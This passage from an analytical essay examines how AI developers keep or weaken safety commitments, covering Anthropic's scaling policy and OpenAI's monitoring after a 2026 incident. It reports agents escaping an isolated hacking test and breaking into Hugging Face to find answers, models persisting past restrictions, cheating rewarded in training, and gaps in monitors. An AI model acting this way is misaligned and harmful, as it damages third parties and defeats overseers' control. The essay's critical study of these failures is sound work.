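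Temporarily allowing a model's use inside the company exposes fewer people than a public release, and staff may learn things about the model that the audit would miss. But internal use also gives a misaligned model its best opportunity to interfere with safety research or with the training of its successors. The provision set no end date for the temporary permission and didn't require restrictions on the model in the meantime. The person who had allowed the use would also judge how long was "reasonable", which could mean two weeks or five months.

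Risk Reports were supposed to examine these decisions afterwards. Anthropic retired the goal in October, and the current roadmap no longer includes the provision or its conditions. Some internal review continues, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. A fixed limit, such as 14 days of temporary use by a small group of staff, would be easy to add and much easier to check.

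### A trigger that came before the safeguard

Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has changed it four times. It split the threshold in two in March 2025, replaced both parts in version 3.0, clarified the new wording in April 2026 and revised it again in July.

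Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met in two ways. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with automated research as a plausible major cause and further acceleration likely. The threshold would not be met if AI were doing much of the research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were declining.

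According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the consequences are unclear because Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any released model does.

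In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then, nearly four months before the filing. METR had extensive access to private data, so the disagreement suggests that even well-informed people can't tell to within a few months when models cross such a threshold.

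A late trigger matters less if the safeguards are ready. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that it expected to complete most of its goals by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate such research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. One goal was an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The target date for this monitoring was 1 January 2027, 52 days after Anthropic declared the threshold met.

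The 2023 pledge implied that Anthropic would pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards, but version 3.4 allows it to continue and explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has neglected the monitoring, which may well be ready by January. The deadline is clearer than the standard for success. In the policy, the company plans to "achieve" an eyes-on-everything state, whereas the roadmap's heading is "moving toward" one. Before January, Anthropic could specify what share of critical activity the records must cover, so that staff and outsiders can tell whether it has succeeded.

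### Was dropping the pause commitment justified?

In defence, Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can make a company less safe. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models almost as severely. Staff preparing for the higher standard could gamble on solutions that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. Rigid rules also tempt staff to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, and can take people away from more useful safety work.

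In Karnofsky's view, responsible scaling policies were mainly meant to push companies to build safeguards, test ideas that governments might later require, and create agreement about the risks, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause. A pause by one company might achieve little while the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and could look like a false alarm. Karnofsky doesn't rule out that a unilateral pause might someday be the best choice, but opposes promising one in advance.

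This is a strong argument against keeping a promise that nobody could fulfil, but a weaker one for replacing it with public goals. Anthropic could instead have made smaller binding promises that did not require solving an impossible security problem. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, suggest minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability.

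Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have alarmed governments and the public in a way that a Risk Report won't, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also object that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep. They particularly value the reports on models used only inside the company.

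Under its old policy, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. Now it starts with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do better or if it gains a clear lead. The two policies could in theory lead to the same safeguards, but in practice Anthropic no longer has to justify a weaker safeguard. Instead, someone has to show that the conditions for a stronger one have been met.

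The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking trust. Williams and Freund report similar complaints and agree that the company gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for it. The accusation seems fair, even if version 3.0 is the better policy. Anthropic can reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy and that the exception for careless rivals was public, but the exception was in a footnote, and the company's reputation benefited for more than two years from people believing the stronger version of the commitment.

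Mowshowitz (2026) later takes a more mixed view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, crediting the company with bold stands that required considerable sacrifice but calling some of its other actions deeply disappointing. Mowshowitz concludes that a developer can be the best available and still not be good enough.

Anthropic kept its promise where it called the cost "reasonable", as with ASL-3, and withdrew it where keeping it might have required a long halt. Anyone who relies on a developer's promise of future safeguards should therefore consider what the developer would have to give up to keep it, since a promise to install a better classifier is more reliable than a promise to stop selling a product.

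### OpenAI's adjustment clause and compute pledge

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company said it would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

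OpenAI's clause was narrower in one respect than the exception Anthropic had at the time. It applied only after a rival had released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. A release is easier for outsiders to confirm. But each company would decide for itself whether its condition was met, and might feel commercial pressure to decide that it was. If two developers may each relax their safeguards when the other does, one mistaken judgement could lower the standard at both.

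A promise of resources avoids some of these problems, because a company can set money or computing power aside without waiting for a trigger. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

The team that was supposed to use the computing power lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI has continued to do alignment research and could argue that it still has time, since the four years don't end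 until July 2027.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 1.25% of it after four years. OpenAI also published no schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell after one year whether it was behind. A pledge of 5% of all computing power each year, with an annual report of the amount used, would have started lower but been far easier to check.

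### The Seoul deadline

Governments have tried to get similar promises from many developers at once. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain how it would assess severe risks, at what point it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below that point. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that point, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

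Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, but the deadline led several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, to publish theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six.

Other signatories missed the deadline. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, a year after the deadline, so at least four of the original 16 signatories still had none. This record is much worse than aviation's. The commitments were voluntary and had no penalty, so a company that ignored the deadline lost little.

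Published frameworks can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only about 50%. Few companies put numbers on the risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would pause.

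The scores depend on the choice of criteria, and a young industry will compare badly with aviation or nuclear power. They also measure what companies wrote, so a developer with good safeguards and a vague document would score badly. But vagueness is a fault in a commitment, because nobody can tell whether the company has broken it. The study came out two months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it assessed the company while the pause commitment was still in place.

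## Release and monitoring decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A developer with an incomplete safeguard can run the system anyway, restrict its use, or wait. OpenAI and Anthropic each did all three in 2026, and their decisions are better evidence than their written policies of how they treat an unfinished safeguard.

The choice is partly a tradeoff between harm and information. Each month, the developer with a million agent sessions flags 5.6 harmful ones with its interim monitor and misses 4.4. If it allowed only a tenth as many sessions, it would flag about 0.6 a month and miss about 0.4. If it waited, it would miss none and learn nothing from use. Restricting use therefore reduces harm and information by the same factor, unless the developer uses the smaller scale to watch each session more closely.

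### OpenAI's long-running model

The strongest example in support of restricted use is an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use and monitored it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Its persistence made it useful for hard problems but also harder to contain. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing tests had not captured the resulting failures.

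OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and the monitor that follows a whole session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which it had done poorly, and let users see more of what the model was doing. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false. This is a weak point because the user wants the work finished, and Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw.

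OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July 2026. It deserves credit for pausing the model while it built the new monitor. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who called the model "a well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's own work.

### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal settings in which the model had misbehaved and tested it there again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity.

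This is encouraging, but a small set can't establish much. If it contained 20 severe actions and the safeguards caught every one, the true miss rate for such actions could still be as high as about 14%. OpenAI also notes that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Some of the improvement could therefore be luck, especially if OpenAI chose cases in which the old controls had failed. Rerunning the same cases with the old controls would show how much of the improvement came from the new ones.

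The test's main limitation is that it included only misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed, so its result provides no evidence about unnoticed failures. A larger replay would have the same limitation.

The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one missed case, the model issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did no damage. Calling that case "low-severity" comes close to the guardrail fallacy of judging safety by outcomes, since the next such command might not time out.

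OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access. It described their first version as "deliberately conservative" and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. Starting strict and relaxing later is safer than the usual order of shipping a weaker safeguard and promising a stronger one. But relaxing the safeguards can also make them catch less, so OpenAI should repeat the replay test after each adjustment.

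### The Hugging Face incident

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much worse failure, saying that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible.

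OpenAI was testing how well two models, a research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack when its agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had intentionally left the long-running model's new safeguards off during this evaluation because the purpose was to test hacking.

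OpenAI had a good reason to remove safeguards that refuse or block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, though the monitor would need to distinguish attacks on the test's target, which the models were supposed to carry out, from attacks on anything else. Without such a monitor, OpenAI relied mainly on isolation to make up for the missing safeguards, and ordinary security alerts were the main way to find out that isolation had failed.

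OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the sequence of warnings and responses:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent in a training run using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a hacking evaluation; staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
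| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and stops the evaluations |

OpenAI therefore had several warnings before the breach, and it accepts in its report that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The company repaired the weakness it had found on 5 July. It restarted the evaluations two days after the repair, but agents found another way out within a day. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood how significant the agents' behaviour was. Staff treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software when it was also a problem with the models, much as AECL had focused on the Therac-25's cursor key.

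OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but not very impressive, because monitoring rebuilt after studying an incident should at least catch that incident. An alert would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did in June.

OpenAI did let outsiders examine what had happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour.

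### The gap in research monitoring

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, rather than monitoring every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools.

Concentrating a limited monitor on the riskiest work is sensible if the developer ranks the risks correctly. With hindsight, OpenAI ranked the risk of this evaluation badly. The evaluation combined highly capable models, reduced refusals and instructions to attack software, and it probably seemed safe only because OpenAI trusted the isolation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called closely watching agents' records "101 of agent monitoring".

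OpenAI's descriptions of the old system also differ. The August post lists reinforcement learning of its most advanced models among the areas on which monitoring had focused, while the technical report says the focus was internal coding "rather than research workloads". The difference matters because the models involved in the breach had learned some of their misbehaviour in training. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the prototype, partly because the training had rewarded this behaviour.

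### The two-week pause

After discovering the breach, OpenAI shut down the service that its models used to run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, while it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

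OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had another reason to strengthen them, because on 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Forlini writes that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Still, the company had chosen to wait while it closed a gap, instead of continuing to train and promising to fix it.

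Pausing work on one model does not necessarily reduce total activity. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the company tightened its security on 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2% that week, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Based on these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

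This could still have made OpenAI safer, since the other models may have been less capable. But a developer that restricts one system should check which systems its staff use instead. If those have weaker monitors, harm could increase even though the restriction worked as planned.

### What the wider monitor covers

OpenAI now monitors its models in several stages. Small classifiers continuously read a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. In August the company required this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By late October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, with four automated layers before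 a human response.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, those staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This pause rule is probably the most valuable change, because in June staff saw an alert and let the run continue.

The clock for the 30-minute target starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, not when the activity begins, so OpenAI could meet the target even if the system took two days to recognise a harmful sequence. A better measure would be the time from the first harmful action to the pause, which the company could test with planted cases.

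Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The effect on OpenAI's whole computing budget depends on how much of its work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose that share. If OpenAI monitored half of its total computing, monitoring would need computing power equal to about 10% of that total. This helps explain why OpenAI had been selective about what it monitored, and it gives the company a reason to become selective again once people stop paying attention to the incident.

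Outsiders have tested only the earlier system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The testers found that it did not cover some agent traffic or any reinforcement learning runs, and had other weaknesses an agent could in principle have exploited. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

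OpenAI aims to eventually monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, so the wider monitor is also an interim measure. In its technical report, OpenAI set no date for reaching that goal.

### Claude Mythos Preview: restricting who could use it

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

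Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a model of the same class for general use. Before widening access, Anthropic gave the public version, Fable 5, safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt most developers. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, Anthropic could keep it from the public for two months with little risk of a rival overtaking it. A developer that was behind would have found the same decision much harder.

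Restricting outside customers also did nothing to reduce risks inside Anthropic, where staff were using Mythos Preview in April under the partial monitoring described in its risk update.

### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that OpenAI could withhold a new model for failing its safety standard, even under heavy pressure to release.

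Holding back a release protects the public only from harm that depends on public access. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and the long-running model misbehaved during internal use. For such models, the most important decisions are the developer's earlier ones about whether to train the model, give it tools or let staff use it.

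Anthropic delayed work at several of these stages in autumn 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays in an essay on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as a single delay, but they had different purposes:

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were below the standard it thought more capable models required |
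| Full internal use of a frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment |

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the pretraining delay did not follow a security incident. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also promised in its roadmap intensive monitoring of internal AI development for that month.

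Anthropic will therefore review its progress in January and start only if that progress is satisfactory. This is better than the imagined company's original plan, because a late safeguard prolongs the wait rather than the period of risk. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether its progress is satisfactory. It could make that decision easier to check by publishing, before January, the results it wants to see.

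Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's delays are meant to show rivals that a company can slow down without stopping, but they will influence rivals only if customers, staff or governments reward Anthropic for them.

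Amodei also announced that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Two weeks may be too short to find a subtle problem, but the limit is easy to check, unlike the "reasonable period" that Anthropic previously allowed for finishing an audit after internal use began.

### Early warning or endless patching?

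OpenAI thinks its long-running model shows the value of starting small. If the company had waited for its tests to find the problem, it might have waited indefinitely or released the model without noticing the problem.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for pausing and for publishing a candid account, but objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and don't address its willingness to do so to finish a task. Mowshowitz writes that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb," because a more capable model will find ways around restrictions that no one has anticipated. Mowshowitz adds that some of the known escapes came to light because the model openly reported what it had done, so a less forthcoming model might leave fewer clues.

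The Hugging Face incident offers some support for each view. OpenAI can argue that the lesson from its long-running model was correct but that the company hadn't applied it to the evaluation. Its later experiments fit this argument, since the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests when OpenAI used the instructions and software setup from its ordinary products.

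However, Mowshowitz's criticism seems stronger on the underlying cause. In both cases, models went beyond their instructions to complete a task, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. A tendency that falls a hundredfold in one software setup may return in another. OpenAI has partly accepted this point, since it now applies its alignment methods at more stages of training and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour before it expands a run. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests to measure "known risks", and monitoring and adversarial audits to look for others.

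A developer could use its own incident log to check whether its fixes address underlying problems or only individual failures. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a log contained 40 failures and 10 kinds had occurred only once, that chance would be about one in four. If it fell from one model to the next, the fixes would probably be addressing the underlying problem. If it stayed at one in four, the developer should expect more new kinds of failure and keep access restricted. The estimate covers only failures that somebody can detect, so it should count as a minimum.

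### Which gaps the companies declared in advance

| Case | Decision | Known or declared beforehand | Disclosed only after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Restrict, pause, then restrict again | OpenAI expected surprises but named no specific gap | Its tests had missed the failures, and controls on single actions could miss a harmful sequence |
| OpenAI's hacking evaluations | Run | OpenAI knew internally that the deployment safeguards were off | The public learned this on 21 July, and learned on 18 August that monitoring had not covered all tool-using runs |
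| Anthropic's evaluations | Run | The April risk update declared that the main monitor left out most of them | Staff had generally reviewed only a sample of high-risk transcripts, after the fact |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restrict | Anthropic declared the leap in hacking ability | No incident prompted the restriction |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Wait | OpenAI announced that the model fell short of its bar | OpenAI withheld the model before any public use |
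| Anthropic's new frontier models | Wait | Anthropic declared that its misuse classifiers were below standard | The company held the models back before general release |

Both companies were fairly open about safety gaps that led them to restrict a model or wait, but less open about gaps in systems they kept running. This is understandable, since disclosing a gap in a live system makes a company look careless and may help attackers, while announcing a delay makes it look careful. As a result, public statements about delays are a poor guide to how much risk a developer is currently accepting.

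Anthropic's April update is the main exception, but declaring the gap did not stop Claude models from gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The declaration would have done more good if Anthropic had then watched the riskiest evaluations in real time or postponed them.

Companies have also begun to disclose more of what they find afterwards. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of misbehaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. Such reports help other developers, but they describe what a model did, so they may not reveal a gap in monitoring until something goes wrong there.

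Outside testers can find some gaps before they lead to an incident. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and that none seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Testers at both companies had close access to internal systems, so developers can let outsiders look for gaps without publishing instructions for exploiting them.

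Developers could also safely publish the share of their tool-using AI activity that they monitor, with separate figures for training, evaluations and staff use. An attacker would learn little from a figure such as 60% for evaluations, but the public would know that the other 40% ran without the monitor and could ask what other safeguards covered it in the meantime.

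## Why promised upgrades arrive late or shrink

OpenAI has set no date for monitoring every workload where a model can use tools, so nobody can say when that upgrade is late. A promise with a date is easier to check, but lateness is only the most visible kind of slippage. Slippage here means any way a developer delivers less than it promised.

### Five forms of slippage

The imagined company promised that by 31 March it would have a monitor that follows every session from beginning to end, wherever the session starts. Suppose it also promised to switch the agent off if the agent ever tried to get round its restrictions. The company could fall short of these promises in five ways, though new evidence about the risk might justify any of them.

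| Form | What the company does | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | Moves the new monitor from March to June | A trial shows that the new monitor misses harm the old one catches |
| Narrower scope | Follows whole sessions, but only those started from the main tool | Tests show that the agent can't do lasting damage in the others |
| Redefined standard | Declares that a monitor which checks five actions at a time is the full measure | It catches as much planted harm as the original design |
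| Trigger never declared met | Calls every attempt to get round a restriction ambiguous | Outside testers trace the attempts to an ordinary software fault |
| Withdrawal | Cancels the new monitor and keeps the old one | The agent no longer has the permissions that made the new monitor necessary |

A team that is about to miss a promised date, such as 31 March, can narrow the upgrade's scope and finish on time. A record that lists only missed dates will therefore make the company look more reliable than it is.

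Whether a change to a promised upgrade is justified depends on what prompted it. If the company has learned something new about the risk, the change may be a reasonable revision, and keeping the old promise could waste effort. If it has learned only that the upgrade is expensive or hard to build, the risk is the same as when it made the promise, and the change is slippage.

Companies often have both kinds of reason when they change a promised upgrade, and they naturally emphasise the better one. It helps to ask whether the company would have made the same change if the original upgrade had been finished and free. Another clue is whether its changes ever add protection, because a company that follows the evidence should sometimes find that it needs more than it promised.

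Cost and difficulty can still be good reasons to change a plan, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment to pause. But the promise of a stronger monitor was part of the case for running the agent with a weak one. A company that drops that promise because of cost has to make the case again without the promise, and may have to restrict the agent.

Outsiders may not even agree whether slippage has occurred. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that the company hadn't done so. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could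 also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it couldn't. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability.

If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI redefined its standard. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the safeguards depend on a trigger that the company judges with tests it admits are only proxies. The test results are evidence about risk, but OpenAI's interpretation of the framework isn't, and the company could have published that interpretation before it had a model to release.

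### Optimistic plans

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days.

Professionals make the same mistake. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found that 60–80% ran over on effort or schedule, with average effort overruns of 30–40%. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects in 2011 and found that some did far worse than average, with about one in six costing roughly 200% more than budgeted and running almost 70% over schedule. With that delay, an upgrade planned for three months would take just over five, and if use of the agent doubled every three months, the extra misses would more than double.

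Some of this optimism may be deliberate. Flyvbjerg has argued that planners of large infrastructure projects understate costs to win approval, and a team that wants to launch in January has a similar reason to promise the upgrade by March. A company can correct for both kinds of optimism by checking how late its earlier upgrades were. If they took 50% longer than planned on average, it should design the restrictions on its agent to last four and a half months instead of three.

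### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A company can break a promise that it sincerely meant and could have kept. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. People foresee this and build anyway. The policy is "time-inconsistent", meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer the best action when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

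The imagined company has the same problem. Suppose a January launch is worth $100,000 to it, but its largest customer will accept the launch only if the company promises to switch the agent off in April if the new monitor is late. The monitor has an even chance of being late. If it is, switching the agent off would cost the company $60,000 in lost work. Leaving it on would cost the company $20,000 in expected damage and the customer another $50,000.

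| What happens | Expected value to the company in January |
|---|---|
| The company promises and would keep its word | $100,000 − ½ × $60,000 = $70,000 |
| The company promises and would break its word | $100,000 − ½ × $20,000 = $90,000 |
| The customer doesn't believe the promise and refuses | $0 |

The promise is worth making in January, because $70,000 is better than nothing. But if the monitor is behind schedule in April, the company saves $40,000 by breaking the promise, even though this leaves the company and the customer together $10,000 worse off than if the company had kept it. A customer who expects this will refuse the launch.

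The company would therefore benefit from a penalty it couldn't escape. With any penalty above $40,000, keeping the promise in April would be cheaper than breaking it, so the customer could believe the promise and the company would never have to pay the penalty. Damage to the company's reputation might be a large enough penalty, but only if customers can tell that it broke the promise.

### When the gap starts to look normal

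People also get used to a gap while they wait for the upgrade. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found such damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and concluded that there was still a safe margin, so the flights continued. Later flights brought worse damage, and the engineers accepted that too. Vaughan argues that they were mostly following NASA's rules and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one.

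By the summer of 1985, engineers were working on a stronger joint for the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA had also placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, but a manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, which must have been reassuring. But by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a disaster rate as high as one flight in eight.

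Many deviations that people learn to tolerate are harmless, so being used to a gap doesn't prove that it is dangerous. But a spring with no known incidents would make the imagined company's missing monitor look less urgent whether or not the old one was catching the harm. Anyone deciding on an extension in April should compare the gap with the standard the company set in January rather than with what it accepted in March.

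### Staff and competitors

The engineers who could finish an upgrade are often the ones a company wants for its next product. Once an interim monitor is running, the upgrade seems less urgent, while a new model has a launch date and customers waiting for it. Anthropic had a better reason than most when it postponed one of its security goals in 2026, since it needed the staff for other security work.

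Taking half the team off a job roughly doubles the time it takes, and sending them back near the deadline may not help. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the existing team has to stop work to train them.

Competition makes a promise more expensive to keep. If a rival could take the imagined company's customers during a shutdown, switching off the agent might cost $120,000 instead of $60,000. The promise would still be worth making in January, but the penalty needed to enforce it would rise from $40,000 to $100,000.

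Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. A delay would have hurt that effort, though this doesn't prove that competition influenced how the company read its own framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that when commitments conflict with releasing a model, they "seem to give way". The group looks for broken commitments, so it is likely to notice those more than the ones companies keep to their own disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 despite strong competition.

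### Twelve years to install automatic train braking

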